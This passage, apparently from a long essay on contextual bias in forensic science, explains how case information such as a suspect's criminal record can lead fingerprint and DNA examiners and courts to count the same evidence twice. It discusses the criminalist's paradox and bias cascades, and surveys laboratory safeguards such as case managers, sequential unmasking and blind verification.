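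Everyone who picked a face was wrong, because none of the candidates was the man in the image. The experiment therefore can't show whether a record would help people to find the right man when he is among the candidates. (Whether context can improve accuracy, and what a court loses if it does, is a matter for the court's side of the calculation.)

It is unclear how far results from laypeople apply to professionals. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment at a mock crime scene in which biasing information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as students, and they describe it as the only direct comparison of experts and novices. But Langenburg and colleagues had compared experts and laypeople on fingerprints ten years earlier, and the experts resisted suggestions that misled the laypeople.

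### How often the prints match

Examiners who know nothing about a suspect still learn from experience how often prints match. In Searston, Tangen and Eva's second experiment, participants judged pairs of prints with case information and were told after each one whether they were right. They learned to associate certain kinds of case with a match or a non-match, and their accuracy fell when later pairs contradicted that association. In a third experiment with no case information, participants did worse on prints that resembled ones they had seen before, apparently because they repeated the earlier answer.

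In *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, Growns and Kukucka (2021) varied how often the prints matched. Untrained participants missed more matches when matches were rare, and declared more false matches when non-matches were rare. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners face the first problem, since they rarely see the tumour or weapon they are looking for. Fingerprint examiners may face the second. Curley and colleagues quote researchers who say that the balance in forensic work "is almost certainly not 50:50", and think that samples from real cases are more likely to match than not.

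An examiner who takes into account how often pairs match will make more false identifications of this kind, even if the reasoning is perfect. Suppose the examiner in Thompson's model expects half of all pairs to match and has an identification threshold of 2.97, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 50. If nine in ten pairs match instead, the prior odds are nine times as high, so a likelihood ratio of about 5.6 is enough and the threshold falls to about 2.23. Among 1,000 pairs, of which 900 come from the same finger, the examiner makes about 140 more correct identifications and only one more false one. But the chance of falsely identifying an innocent suspect rises from 0.15 to about 1.3 per cent.

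## How the court can count the same information twice

An examiner can have accurate beliefs about criminal records, reason from them correctly and still mislead a court. The court usually hears about the defendant's record from someone else too, so if the examiner's report already takes it into account, the record counts twice toward the verdict.

### Odds of 80 to 1 instead of 20 to 1

Suppose the examiner in the running example combines the record's factor of 4 with the features' 1,000 and testifies that the findings are 4,000 times more probable if the suspect left the print than if someone else did. The court assumes that this number describes the ridges. It then learns about the conviction from the prosecutor, correctly gives it a factor of 4, and calculates

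$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{200}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{4}_{\text{record, heard in court}}\times\underbrace{4\times 1{,}000}_{\text{examiner's report}}=80$$

The correct odds are 20 to 1, but the court arrives at 80 to 1 because it doesn't know that the 4,000 already accounts for the suspect's record. The bias factor is still 1, since nobody has a false belief about records or ridges. In the 201,000 imaginary investigations, 420 suspects have a record and matching features, and 20 of them did not leave the print. At odds of 80 to 1, the court would expect only about five.

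Double counting can change the court's decisions. Suppose the court accepts the source proposition only above odds of 50 to 1, because it considers one mistaken finding against a suspect as bad as 50 in a suspect's favour. At the correct odds of 20 to 1, it should not find that any of the 420 suspects left the print, though 400 of them did. If double counting raises the odds to 80 to 1, the court finds that all 420 did, and is wrong about 20. By its own standard, those 20 mistakes are as bad as 1,000 in suspects' favour, which is two and a half times as bad as the 400 it would have made without double counting.

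Counting information twice makes the court's odds wrong by the factor the information should have changed them by, so stronger information causes a larger error. If a confession should multiply the odds by 50, and both the examiner and the court count it, the court's odds will be 50 times too high. The error can also favour a suspect. A clean record has a factor of two thirds, so an examiner who included it would report 667 instead of 1,000. If the court also counted the clean record, its odds would be 2.2 to 1 instead of 3.3 to 1.

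If the judge keeps the conviction from the jury, the jury will multiply 1/200 by 4,000 and get odds of 20 to 1. Those are the right odds for a suspect with a record, but the judge wanted the jury to decide without considering the record. The defence can't argue that the conviction is old or unrelated, because it doesn't know that the conviction is part of the evidence.

An examiner who reports categories and lowers the identification threshold because of the record causes the same problem without doing any arithmetic. In Thompson's model, lowering the threshold reduces the likelihood ratio of an identification from 430 to about 126. A court that relied on the usual error rates and also knew about the record would multiply 430 by 1/50 and get odds of 8.6 to 1, when the correct odds are 2.5 to 1.

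### The criminalist's paradox

Thompson named the criminalist's paradox in 2011. In Thompson's example, an examiner can't decide whether a smudged print matches the suspect's, then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object and reports a match. The argument that something has gone wrong has five steps.

1. A confession is usually good evidence that the suspect touched the object, and so that the suspect left the print.
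2. An examiner who uses confessions to settle close calls will therefore be right more often.
3. The same examiner will also report more matches between prints from different people, which makes a reported match weaker evidence.
4. The court hears about the confession separately and takes the match as independent confirmation.
5. The court therefore gives the evidence too much weight and is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

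A calculation with criminal records in place of confessions shows how steps 2 and 3 can both be true, though they may seem to contradict each other. In this example, the print's features have a likelihood ratio of only 100, and the examiner has to say whether the suspect or someone else is the more probable source. Such features appear in 3,000 of the 201,000 investigations.

| | Suspect left the print | Someone else did |
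|---|---|---|
| Suspect has a record | 400 | 200 |
| Suspect has no record | 600 | 1,800 |

An examiner who doesn't know whether the suspect has a record will always answer "someone else" and be right 2,000 times. An examiner who reads the files will name the suspect whenever there is a record and be right 2,200 times. The second examiner is right more often but also wrongly attributes 200 prints to suspects, all of whom have records, while the first never makes this mistake.

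Thompson gives figures for how much this weakens a reported match. Suppose an examiner who knows nothing about the case reports a false match once in every 10,000 comparisons of different people's prints. If hearing about a confession raises that rate to 2 in 10,000 and nothing else changes, a match loses half its value as evidence. If the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the match loses 90 per cent. The examiner will also find more true matches, which offsets some of the loss. But an examiner who already finds 64 per cent of them can find at most about 1.6 times as many.

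Step 4 depends on whether the examiner used the confession, which the court doesn't know. If the examiner didn't know about the confession, the only link between the confession and the match is whether the suspect left the print, so the court can multiply their factors. If the examiner used the confession, a false confession can produce a false match, and the court will have two pieces of evidence that are wrong for the same reason.

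Thompson accepts that this would matter less if the other evidence always pointed in the right direction. But a fingerprint comparison is most valuable when the other evidence is wrong, and an examiner who goes along with that evidence can't correct it. *The relevance principle from a causal perspective* (Gebharter and Sikorski, 2026) gives an example in which the mistake frees a murderer. A fingerprint examiner slightly favours a match, hears that the DNA from the weapon does not match, and reports no match. The court sees two results in the suspect's favour and acquits. If it had seen one result on each side, it might have asked for more tests.

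### The principle of total evidence

Telling examiners to ignore a reliable confession conflicts with the principle of total evidence, which requires anyone judging a hypothesis to use all the relevant evidence available. Philosophers often attribute the principle to Rudolf Carnap, who defended it with a courtroom example. Carnap wrote that if a judge disregarded relevant facts about a defendant's guilt, "everybody would regard such a procedure as wrong".

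Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) argue in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* that the principle should not apply to forensic examiners. In their counterexample, a fingerprint expert works in a laboratory that does not hide other test results from its staff. The print from the scene is too poor to support an identification, but a colleague has analysed DNA from the same print, and the result points to the suspect. The expert would reach a more reliable conclusion by using the DNA result, so the principle of total evidence requires the expert to use it. However, the court will also receive the DNA result, and it will count that result twice if the expert's conclusion already depends on it.

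The DNA evidence is excellent, and the reason for ignoring it is that someone else will use it. Sikorski and Gebharter stress that the evidence itself is sound, because a defender of the principle could dismiss cases where people already leave out evidence from unreliable studies or unethical experiments.

They expect critics to object that forensic science is a special case, and reply with the example of a clinical trial that tests whether a substance is toxic. The scientist knows the results of earlier trials but can't enter them as data in the new one. Using them to choose the participants or the main outcome could reproduce the earlier trials' flaws. This example is less convincing, as they partly admit, because scientists do use earlier results to design trials, often for good reasons. The parallel is closest when someone later combines all the trials in a meta-analysis, a statistical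 summary of many studies. If the new trial's result already included the earlier results, the meta-analysis would count those earlier results twice.

Sikorski and Gebharter propose two revised principles for people who follow a well-defined procedure. One limits the evidence to what the procedure can take as input. A fingerprint comparison can use the shape of the ridges and the conditions under which the finger left them, but not a DNA result. The other limits the evidence to task-relevant information, as the National Commission on Forensic Science defines it. Both principles exclude the DNA result in their example, but they may differ in other cases, and Sikorski and Gebharter leave open when to prefer each one. They keep the original principle for judges, who have no fixed procedure and should consider everything.

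A defender of the original principle of total evidence has a good reply to the counterexample. The principle concerns what someone should conclude about a hypothesis, and the conflict arises only because the expert has to announce a conclusion about who left the print. An expert can instead report a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for the features while being privately certain, on all the evidence, that the suspect left the print. The court then applies the principle by using every piece of evidence once.

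### Whether context makes examiners more accurate

Curley and colleagues argue that critics of contextual bias have overlooked its possible benefits. Most pairs of prints in real casework probably match, so information that pushes examiners towards the prosecution's view may also push them towards the truth. They cite Whitman and Koppl, who think it can be rational for examiners to combine the physical evidence with prior beliefs about guilt. They also cite Gigerenzer and Goldstein's research on mental shortcuts, which suggests that people can decide quickly and accurately from a few good cues learned from experience. However, examiners seldom get the feedback that such learning needs.

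Curley and colleagues also suggest that context may make decisions more consistent, because the 17 analysts who interpreted the gang rape mixture without it disagreed with one another. But the only conclusion reached with context came from a single laboratory, so there is no way to tell whether analysts given the context would have agreed more.

The best experimental evidence that Curley and colleagues cite in *Reply* is a 2017 study by Stevenage and Bennett, in which participants knew the DNA result before they compared fingerprints. They report that this knowledge helped participants when the DNA result was correct and harmed them when it was wrong. DNA results are usually correct, so knowing them should improve an examiner's accuracy on average.

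In a published commentary on their review, Thompson accepts that examiners may become more accurate in this way, "but only by delving into matters beyond their scientific expertise". The psychologist Jeff Kukucka, whom Sikorski and Gebharter quote, replied that a person with no training could reach a respectable accuracy rate by copying the DNA result, and that it would be absurd to call that person a fingerprint expert.

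If a fingerprint examiner copied the DNA result, the court would lose a check on DNA errors. Suppose, using made-up figures, that DNA tests wrongly implicate 1 in 100 innocent suspects and that an examiner working alone is right 80 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 innocent suspects, the DNA test would wrongly implicate 100, and the examiner working alone would exclude 80 of them. An examiner who copied the DNA result would be right 99 per cent of the time but would exclude none of the 100.

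A court that convicted only when both results agreed would therefore convict 20 of these innocent people if the examiner worked alone and 100 if the examiner copied. If the DNA test correctly implicates 99 per cent of guilty suspects, the court would convict about 79 per cent of them with an independent examiner and 99 per cent with one who copied. Copying could increase the total number of correct verdicts, so step 5 of the paradox is not true of every court. It depends on how the court combines the evidence and how much worse it considers a false conviction than a false acquittal. But a court that preferred the verdicts it reached with copying could get the same ones from the DNA test alone.

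Copying is the extreme case, but examiners who only lean towards the other evidence may still add something. Thompson cites medical evidence that even partial influence can do harm. In a 1986 study, specialists interpreting heart ultrasound scans gave many more false positives when they knew the patient's history, symptoms and other test results. The treating doctor needs all that information to make a diagnosis, but the specialist's job is to tell the doctor what the scan adds.

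In *Reply*, Curley and colleagues deny that they want examiners to start using task-irrelevant information, and agree that the criminalist's paradox is an important argument against it. They object to treating the paradox as the end of the debate. If context makes the examiner's conclusion more accurate and the court still reaches the correct verdict, they write, the paradox "may only be a theoretical paradox of logic". They want researchers to test this in realistic conditions, which is reasonable because nobody has tested the effect on real verdicts. Sikorski and Gebharter doubt that anyone can, because researchers would have to know which verdicts were correct and control what the examiners had heard.

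But *Reply* goes too far in suggesting that context is a problem only when it leads both the examiner and the jury to a wrong decision. In the running example, the examiner reports 4,000 in 420 cases. The suspect left the print in 400 of them, but the court's odds are wrong in all 420. This harms the 20 suspects who did not leave the print, because the court cannot tell them apart from suspects against whom the evidence really is worth 80 to 1.

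Curley and colleagues also argue in *Reply* that context can serve as a "sanity check". A surprising result might prompt an examiner to look again and discover that someone had mixed up two samples. This is a benefit, but the examiner doesn't need to know the context before reaching a conclusion to get it. Anyone who later sees that a fingerprint result conflicts with a confession can ask for a second look, and the conflict will be visible only if the examiner hasn't already interpreted the print to fit the confession.

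They also suggest teaching jurors, judges and lawyers that pieces of evidence may depend on one another. They cite an experiment by Thompson and Scurich, in which jurors found experts less credible, and were less likely to convict, after cross-examination about subjectivity and bias. Warnings can make jurors more sceptical, but jurors still don't know how much less weight to give the evidence. In the running example, the juror would have to divide 4,000 by 4, but the examiner may not have noticed the record's influence and so might not be able to give the juror the figure of 4.

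### Six ways to connect information to a crime

Whether a court counts a fact twice also depends on how the fact relates to the crime. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) examine this with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The suspect's guilt affects whether the suspect is the source of a trace, and the source affects the features that the examiner sees. Background information can be a cause or an effect of the guilt, the source or the features, which gives six simple structures.

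For each structure, Gebharter and Sikorski check what an examiner should do under the rule that examiners use only task-relevant information, which they call the relevance principle. They then consider a naive court, which treats the examiner's conclusion and the background information as separate evidence of guilt, and an informed court, which understands the causes and ignores anything that adds nothing to what it already knows.

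| Background information | Place in the structure | May the examiner use it under the relevance principle? | If so used, does a naive court count it twice? | Does an informed court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect had a motive | Cause of guilt | No | Yes | Yes |
| DNA on the weapon matches the suspect | Effect of guilt | No | Yes | Yes |
| The suspect visited the scene innocently on another day | Cause of being the source | No | Yes | Yes |
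| A second examiner's result on the same prints | Effect of being the source | No | Yes | No |
| Contamination of the DNA sample | Cause of the features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Something the features themselves cause | Effect of the features | Yes | Yes | No |

A motive or a DNA match is evidence of guilt whatever the fingerprint examiner concludes, so even an informed court will use it again. The innocent visit makes the suspect more likely to have left the print, and an examiner who knows about it may be readier to report a match. But a court that hears about the visit also has an innocent explanation for the print, which makes the match less incriminating.

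With a naive court, the relevance principle prevents double counting for the first four kinds of information but not for the last two. Contamination is the more important of these two, since an examiner needs to know about it. Gebharter and Sikorski mention the O. J. Simpson trial, in which the defence successfully challenged the DNA evidence by arguing that contamination was possible. If the DNA experts had already allowed for contamination in their conclusions, the jury would have counted it a second time.

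The effect of double counting can be modest. Suppose 1 person in a million shares the suspect's DNA profile, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the suspect's own DNA got into the sample in the laboratory. The likelihood ratio is then about 100 instead of a million. A court that is told the ratio is 100 and then makes its own 1 per cent allowance for contamination will end up with about 50, half the correct figure.

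With an informed court, the relevance principle fails in a different place. It stops the examiner from using a second examiner's result, although Gebharter and Sikorski calculate that this would do no harm. Once an informed court accepts that the suspect is the source, it will ignore the second result, because that result bears on guilt only through the source. The examiner might also combine the two results better than a juror could. (The paper's conclusion counts this case among the principle's successes, but its analysis does not.)

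The principle can fail when a case has a more complex structure, even if the court is informed. Suppose someone framed the suspect by leaving the suspect's belongings and fingerprints at the scene. The framing explains the prints and also bears directly on guilt. Because it is task-relevant, the examiner would use it, and the court would use it again.

Gebharter and Sikorski propose a different replacement rule for each kind of court. If the court is naive, examiners should use no background information that the court will also receive. If the court is informed, they may use information that tells the court nothing more about guilt once it knows whether the suspect is the source. They may also use information that, once the court knows it, makes whether the suspect is the source irrelevant to guilt. Gebharter and Sikorski prefer the rule for informed courts. They think judges and jurors could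 learn the necessary causal reasoning in a crash course because, in their view, people reason better about causes than about bare probabilities.

The rule for naive courts would discard useful information. A court will usually know that a print came off a curved bottle, so the examiner would have to work without that fact. In the earlier bottle example, leaving it out cut the likelihood ratio from 1,000 to 40.

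The rule for informed courts depends on the assumption that the examiner's conclusion settles who left the trace. A real examiner can be wrong, so a second examiner's result is still useful to a court that has heard the first. Even a court that understood the causes would give the second result some weight, and would count it twice if the first examiner had already relied on it.

Gebharter and Sikorski's placement of a second examiner's result is also doubtful. The second examiner forms an opinion by looking at the features, so the features cause the opinion. That is the sixth structure, for which they could find no realistic example. The formal test then gives a bad answer. A colleague's reported match makes it more probable that the features agree, so the test counts the colleague's opinion as task-relevant and implies that a verifier should use it. In the Madrid case, the FBI's outside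 panel thought that knowing a colleague's result had tainted the verification.

Most of these difficulties arise because the examiner in the model reports a conclusion about the source. If the examiner instead reports a likelihood ratio that includes only the fact's effect on the features, the court can also use the fact in its prior odds without counting it twice, as it could with the witness's description of the offender. An examiner can therefore allow for contamination, or for the possibility that someone planted the suspect's belongings, and say so in the report.

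### Cascades and snowballs

Many cases involve several examiners, and each can pass information on. In *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, Dror, Morgan and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. In a bias cascade, the same irrelevant fact passes from one stage of the investigation to the next. In a bias snowball, people influenced by that fact add their own conclusions to what they pass on, so each new examiner is influenced more than the last.

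Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, gives an example of a cascade that begins with a wrong briefing. Police tell a crime scene investigator that a suicide was a homicide, and the investigator fails to collect evidence of suicide. The pathologist then hears the same briefing before the autopsy. A snowball might begin with a DNA analyst who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. If the fingerprint examiner then learns about both the identification and the DNA result, the court will hear the eyewitness's identification directly and again through each expert.

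Dror says that more than 40 per cent of requests for fingerprint examinations reveal the suspect's criminal history, so the conditions for a cascade are common. The table shows what could happen in the running example if there were a second print from the same hand, with a likelihood ratio of 10. In every row, the court knows about the record and correctly multiplies the odds by 4.

| What the examiners know | First examiner reports | Second examiner reports | Court's odds |
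|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows about the record | 1,000 | 10 | 200 to 1 |
| Both know about the record (cascade) | 4,000 | 40 | 3,200 to 1 |
| The second also knows the first's report (snowball) | 4,000 | 160,000 | 12.8 million to 1 |

The last row assumes that the second examiner gives the first report its full weight, which few would do. Even without that assumption, the cascade makes the odds 16 times too high, although both examiners are right about what a record means.

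Thompson describes a real case in which a victim's identification and a DNA result influenced each other. Josiah Sutton, a young Texan, went to prison for rape after the victim identified him and a DNA analyst reported that she could not exclude him as a contributor to a mixed sample. The analyst knew about the identification before the test, which may explain why she overlooked signs that he should have been excluded. The victim knew about the DNA result when she testified, and this seems to have strengthened a shaky identification. The jury thought it had two independent reasons to convict Sutton. Later DNA tests cleared him.

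Dror explains the danger with the Swiss cheese model, which safety experts use to study accidents. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an error gets through only if the holes line up. Three independent checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in 1,000. But if all three checkers rely on the same information and miss the same errors, one in ten still gets through.

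According to *Contextual bias and cross contamination in the forensic sciences*, parties at trials and appeals present evidence of this kind as separate lines that corroborate one another, and lawyers and courts have failed to recognise the problem. One exception came in April 2024, when an Oregon trial court refused to let the prosecution tell the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions. The court's reason, which Dror quotes, was that the second examiner knew those conclusions before starting the analysis.

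*A Probabilistic Formalisation Of Contextual Bias* (Cuellar, Mauro and Luby, 2022), the published version of their paper on bias factors, uses simulations to show how such errors build up. In one simulation, five analysts each examine a different piece of evidence against a suspect. The prior odds are 1 to 10. An analyst finds a match half the time if the suspect is the source and a quarter of the time otherwise, so a match only doubles the odds. The suspect may also have a characteristic that 15 per cent of people have and that has no bearing on who left the evidence.

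All five analysts learn whether the suspect has the characteristic. If the suspect has it, each analyst doubles the odds because of a false belief about it, as in the example about race, and also multiplies them by at least 1.5 by filling in unclear parts of the trace. Each analyst's odds are therefore at least three times too high. In the snowball version, analysts also see earlier results, and each multiplies the odds by one plus the number of earlier analysts who thought the suspect was probably the source.

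Cuellar and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times and concluded that once bias has cascaded or snowballed, there is no way to recover an unbiased estimate. Under the simulation's assumptions, an innocent suspect will most often match on one of the five pieces of evidence, which should give odds of about 1 to 25 that the suspect is the source. If the suspect has the characteristic, a court that trusts all five reports multiplies those odds by five factors of 3, or 243, and gets almost 10 to 1 in favour. In the snowball version, if every analyst thinks the suspect is probably the source, their trust in one another multiplies the odds by a further 120 (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5).

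The errors can't cancel for these suspects because the simulation is set up so that every factor is above 1. For suspects without the characteristic, the false belief multiplies the odds by 0.82 and filling in raises them, so the errors partly offset each other. They cancel almost exactly if about a fifth of each trace is unclear.

Cuellar and colleagues also conclude that even minor biases early in the process can become large ones by the time of the verdict. If each of the five analysts raised the odds by only 20 per cent, rather than threefold, the court's odds would be about 2.5 times too high, and the innocent suspect's odds would rise from 1 to 25 to about 1 to 10.

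## How laboratories keep background information from examiners

A laboratory can keep a suspect's criminal record from being counted twice by not showing it to the examiner. But police often send such information with the evidence, and many laboratories ask for it.

### What police tell the laboratory

Detectives who want a print compared usually fill in a request form. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?*, examined 97 forms used by 148 accredited American laboratories. About one form in six included a request for information that seemed highly biasing and had no discernible relevance to the comparison. In a preliminary account of the project, Gardner and colleagues cite a question about whether the suspect was a flight risk.

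This study is probably the source of Dror's claim that fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40 per cent of the time. But blank forms show only what laboratories ask. A detective may leave the space for criminal history empty, or describe the suspect's past in a space meant for something else, so the true figure could be lower or higher. *What types of information can and do latent print examiners review?* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2023) gives more direct evidence of what examiners can look up. Of the 284 fingerprint examiners surveyed, 90.5 per cent could see the type of offence and 76.1 per cent the suspect's name.

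A laboratory can ask police for less background information. The Wisconsin State Crime Laboratories (2025) tell police to "avoid providing unnecessary details about the case". This costs nothing, but it leaves detectives to judge what a fingerprint examiner needs to know.

### Case managers

Thompson describes two extreme ways to run a laboratory. In one, forensic scientists work alongside detectives, help assess suspects, and then test the evidence themselves, which risks bias. In the other, they receive numbered samples and know nothing about the case, so they may run useless tests because nobody in the laboratory understands what the police need to find out.

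A case manager is a forensic scientist who knows the whole case but does none of the comparisons. The manager talks to the detectives, helps to decide what to test, and gives each examiner only the facts that the task requires. The examiner may learn the rest after recording a result. In the running example, the manager would pass on the two prints and a description of the cash register's surface, and hold back the conviction and the supervisor's remark. The examiner's ratio of 1,000 would then depend only on the prints, and a court that knew about the conviction would get the correct odds of 20 to 1 instead of 80 to 1.

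When a case manager keeps the case record from the examiner, the record cannot change the examiner's prior odds or threshold, or give them a reason to search a blurred area again. The suspect's print can still affect how the examiner reads the trace.

Results differ across experiments on how often case information changes examiners' answers, and in the one by Pena and colleagues, withholding it made no difference. But laboratories have reason to use a case manager even if the effect is small, because the court needs to know that the examiner did not use the conviction. The best assurance of that is a log showing that the examiner never saw it.

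The manager's time costs money, and the manager may wrongly withhold something. In the earlier example, failing to mention the curved bottle would have made the print look like much weaker evidence. Analysts disagree about what they need. In *Perceptions of Task Relevance in Forensic Science* (Gardner, Kelley and colleagues, 2019), a third of the forensic chemists surveyed called the type of offence essential, a third called it irrelevant, and a third said they would read it if it was there. The National Commission on Forensic Science wanted laboratories' written procedures to cover what to withhold.

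A case manager can also be biased. A manager who is sure the suspect is guilty may not bother to test an item that could clear the suspect, and an analyst who knows nothing about the case cannot notice the omission.

Small laboratories may not have anyone to spare as a case manager. The Commission suggests that even two analysts can act as case managers for each other. But an analyst who has managed a case knows too much about it to check the comparison independently, so a laboratory with only two analysts would have to send its prints elsewhere for that check.

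### Sequential unmasking

A case manager can keep a suspect's conviction from the examiner, but the examiner has to see the suspect's print or DNA profile at some point. Sequential unmasking delays this until the examiner has studied the trace and recorded what is in it. A group that included Thompson proposed the method for DNA analysis in 2008.

Suppose a swab from a sexual assault contains DNA from the victim and one unknown man. At each place on the DNA that laboratories test, a person has two numbered variants, one from each parent. The test shows each variant as a peak. At one of these places, the swab has clear peaks at 11, 13 and 16 and a tiny one at 18, which could be real or noise.

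| Stage | What the analyst sees | What the analyst records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result from the swab | The peak at 18 is noise. Each person has two of the variants 11, 13 and 16, or one of them twice. |
| 2 | The victim's profile as well, which is 11 and 13 | The man has 16, together with 11, 13 or a second 16. |
| 3 | The suspect's profile as well, which is 16 and 18 | The suspect does not fit. |

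An analyst who started with the suspect's profile would have a reason to think the peak at 18 is real. If it is, the unknown man must have 16 and 18, like the suspect. If each variant has a frequency of one in ten in the population, 2 per cent of men have that pair, and the likelihood ratio at this place is 50. So the same swab can lead to an exclusion or to evidence against the suspect, depending on whether the analyst saw the suspect's profile first.

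An analyst who records the trace first can still be wrong, because the suspect may be the source and the tiny peak may be real. When there is very little DNA, a variant can also go undetected, which analysts call dropout. Before excluding the suspect, the analyst has to judge how probable dropout would be if the suspect had contributed, which requires seeing the suspect's profile. Thompson points out that an analyst who also knows about the investigation can still be biased at this stage.

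Sequential unmasking protects the reading of the features but not the prior odds or the threshold. An examiner who knows about a suspect's criminal record cannot read a blurred ridge to fit a print they have not yet seen, but the record can make them readier to declare a match once they have seen both prints. A laboratory that wants to prevent both effects also needs a case manager. Sequential unmasking costs little because it changes the order of the work and one person can do it alone.

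According to the Commission, the Netherlands Forensic Institute has adopted the method for DNA, and the FBI and the state laboratories of Virginia and Minnesota have adopted a similar one for fingerprints. The method is harder to apply to fingerprints because a DNA analyst can list every pair of variants that the unknown person might have, but nobody can list every finger that might have left a smudge. A laboratory therefore has to decide what to do about minutiae that the examiner notices only after seeing the suspect's print. Banning them would discard many real features, and accepting them without comment would bring back the problem the method is meant to prevent. The examiner could instead report two figures, one for the features marked beforehand and one for all of them. In the earlier example with three late minutiae, these would be 8 and 1,000.

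Dror and Kukucka have extended the idea to forensic work of all kinds, including work with no reference sample. Dror illustrates why order matters with a shape printed between an A and a 14. People who read from the left see a B, and people who read from the right often see a 13. In the expanded method, an expert starts with the evidence and then receives other relevant information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that the order depends on how biasing, objective and relevant the information is. These criteria can conflict when a confession contains a relevant detail, so someone still has to decide when to tell the examiner.

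*Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is unclear how to apply the expanded method at crime scenes, and that there seem to be no guidelines on what to tell investigators before they arrive. Investigators need to know at least where to look.

### Several reference prints instead of one

Examiners usually receive one suspect's print, which tells them whom the police suspect. A laboratory could instead include prints from people who cannot have left the trace, as police include other faces in an eyewitness line-up, and not reveal which print is the suspect's.

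Giving the examiner five unlabelled prints weakens the effect of a criminal record on the prior odds, even if the examiner has heard about the record. The conditioned prior odds of 1 to 50 correspond to a probability of 1 in 51. The examiner has to divide this probability among the five prints, so each gets 1 in 255. An examiner who requires posterior odds of 10 to 1 would then need a likelihood ratio of about 2,500 to identify any one of them, compared with 500 if given only the suspect's print.

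If the examiner makes a false match, it may be to one of the added prints, and the laboratory will then know it was a mistake, which laboratories seldom learn in casework. Experimental results on the procedure are mixed. Some false matches fall on the added prints instead of on innocent suspects, which makes a match with the suspect more reliable, but the procedure is not better than the usual one in every respect. It also takes more work, since five prints need five comparisons.

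The method can lead to false matches if examiners assume that one of the prints must match. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared four bullets with bullets from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. One was obviously from a different type of gun, but examiners wrongly matched the other three 19.2 per cent of the time. The examiners' professional association found several causes, including that some participants had assumed there had to be a match.

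A line-up would not have prevented the error in the Madrid case, because the FBI examiner was already choosing among 20 candidates from a computer search.

### A second examiner who does not know the answer

In a blind verification, a second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing the first examiner's result, so that result cannot change the second examiner's prior odds or suggest which features to look for. But if both examiners know about the criminal record, it can mislead both of them.

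*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does blind verification of bullet and cartridge case comparisons. A manager hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second examiner and compares their results afterwards. If the results differ, the examiners discuss them, and if they cannot agree, a third examiner does an independent analysis. Of 40 completed blind verifications, eight led to a discussion and none needed a third examiner. The second examiners knew that the verification was blind, so they may have been more careful than usual.

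Scurich and Albright want laboratories to stop using verifiers who already know the first examiner's result. They cite a European study of firearms casework, evidently the one by Mattijssen and colleagues, in which the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner did not know that result. Nobody knew the right answers in those cases, so the study cannot show how many errors the blind checks caught.

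The evidence is better for fingerprints, because researchers know who left the prints in a test. From their retest of examiners, Ulery and colleagues estimated that a blind second examination would contradict 81 per cent of wrong exclusions. By that estimate, a blind check of every exclusion would reduce the wrong exclusions in their original study from 7.5 per cent of same-finger pairs to about 1.4 per cent. A laboratory that verifies only identifications would catch none of these errors.

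Scurich and Albright see no legitimate reason for verification that is not blind. A colleague who knows the first examiner's conclusion can still spot a mislabelled sample or a typing error, which seems worth doing, but this check should not be presented in court as a second opinion. One participant who made a false match in the 2023 firearms test said that a colleague who knew the result had verified it and agreed without further discussion. Blind verification requires a second full comparison and some of a manager's time. In 2018 the Houston laboratory aimed for about one blind verification a month in its firearms section.

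### Reporting a likelihood ratio

An examiner who has already heard about the conviction can still help the court by reporting a likelihood ratio instead of an identification. The report then leaves out the examiner's prior odds and threshold, so the court can use its own. It should also state the circumstances the examiner assumed, such as that the finger slid as it touched the register, so that the court can ask for another ratio if it disagrees. Dror also recommends that laboratories document every communication with police and prosecutors, which would show the court what the examiner had heard.

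The ratio itself may still be wrong, for example if the examiner filled in a blurred minutia because they knew about the conviction. Thompson wants researchers to test whether hearing about other evidence also raises examiners' estimates. Until they do, Thompson advises laboratories to hide task-irrelevant information whichever format they use.

Critics object that nobody has shown examiners can estimate these ratios well. Thompson accepts this but replies that an identification depends on the same estimate, made less visibly. Software can replace part of the estimate. The US Army's crime laboratory, which has its own fingerprint software, changed its wording in 2017 to report how many times more probable the agreement is if the prints share a source than if they don't. But an examiner still chooses the features the software uses. The format also makes reports harder to understand, and readers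 can still commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

### "I would know if I were biased"

Thompson has often asked forensic scientists why they do not hide case information from themselves. They commonly answer that honest, well-trained people do not need to, and some take the question as an insult. An academic colleague who uses DNA tests to identify the fathers of finch chicks told Thompson that she could not publish her results or get funding without blind procedures. But a DNA analyst in a rape case wrote in the laboratory notes, "Need this case to put S. away", referring to the suspect.

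Examiners can't rely on willpower to avoid bias, because people can't observe what influences their own judgement. In an experiment that Thompson cites, shoppers compared four pairs of socks and tended to prefer whichever pair was on the far right. They denied that position had influenced them and talked about the quality of the socks. People may also believe they were influenced when they weren't, like the experts in Hall and Player's experiment who thought that hearing about a murder had affected their analysis.

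An examiner who knew that the record had an influence would still have to guess how much. Suppose the record had raised the ratio from 1,000 to 1,500. Dividing by 4 to compensate would give 375, which is further from 1,000 than the uncorrected 1,500. Dror adds that trying to suppress a bias can make it stronger.

Dror also argues that experience doesn't protect examiners from bias and can make it worse, because experts have stronger expectations about what they will see. This goes a little too far, since the experts in Langenburg and colleagues' experiment resisted suggestions that misled laypeople. But experience doesn't guarantee protection either, as the examiner who verified the Mayfield identification had 35 years of experience.

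Some forensic scientists say that background information helps them reach the right answer. They may be correct, but the court then risks counting that information twice, a problem known as the criminalist's paradox.

### What a laboratory cannot hide

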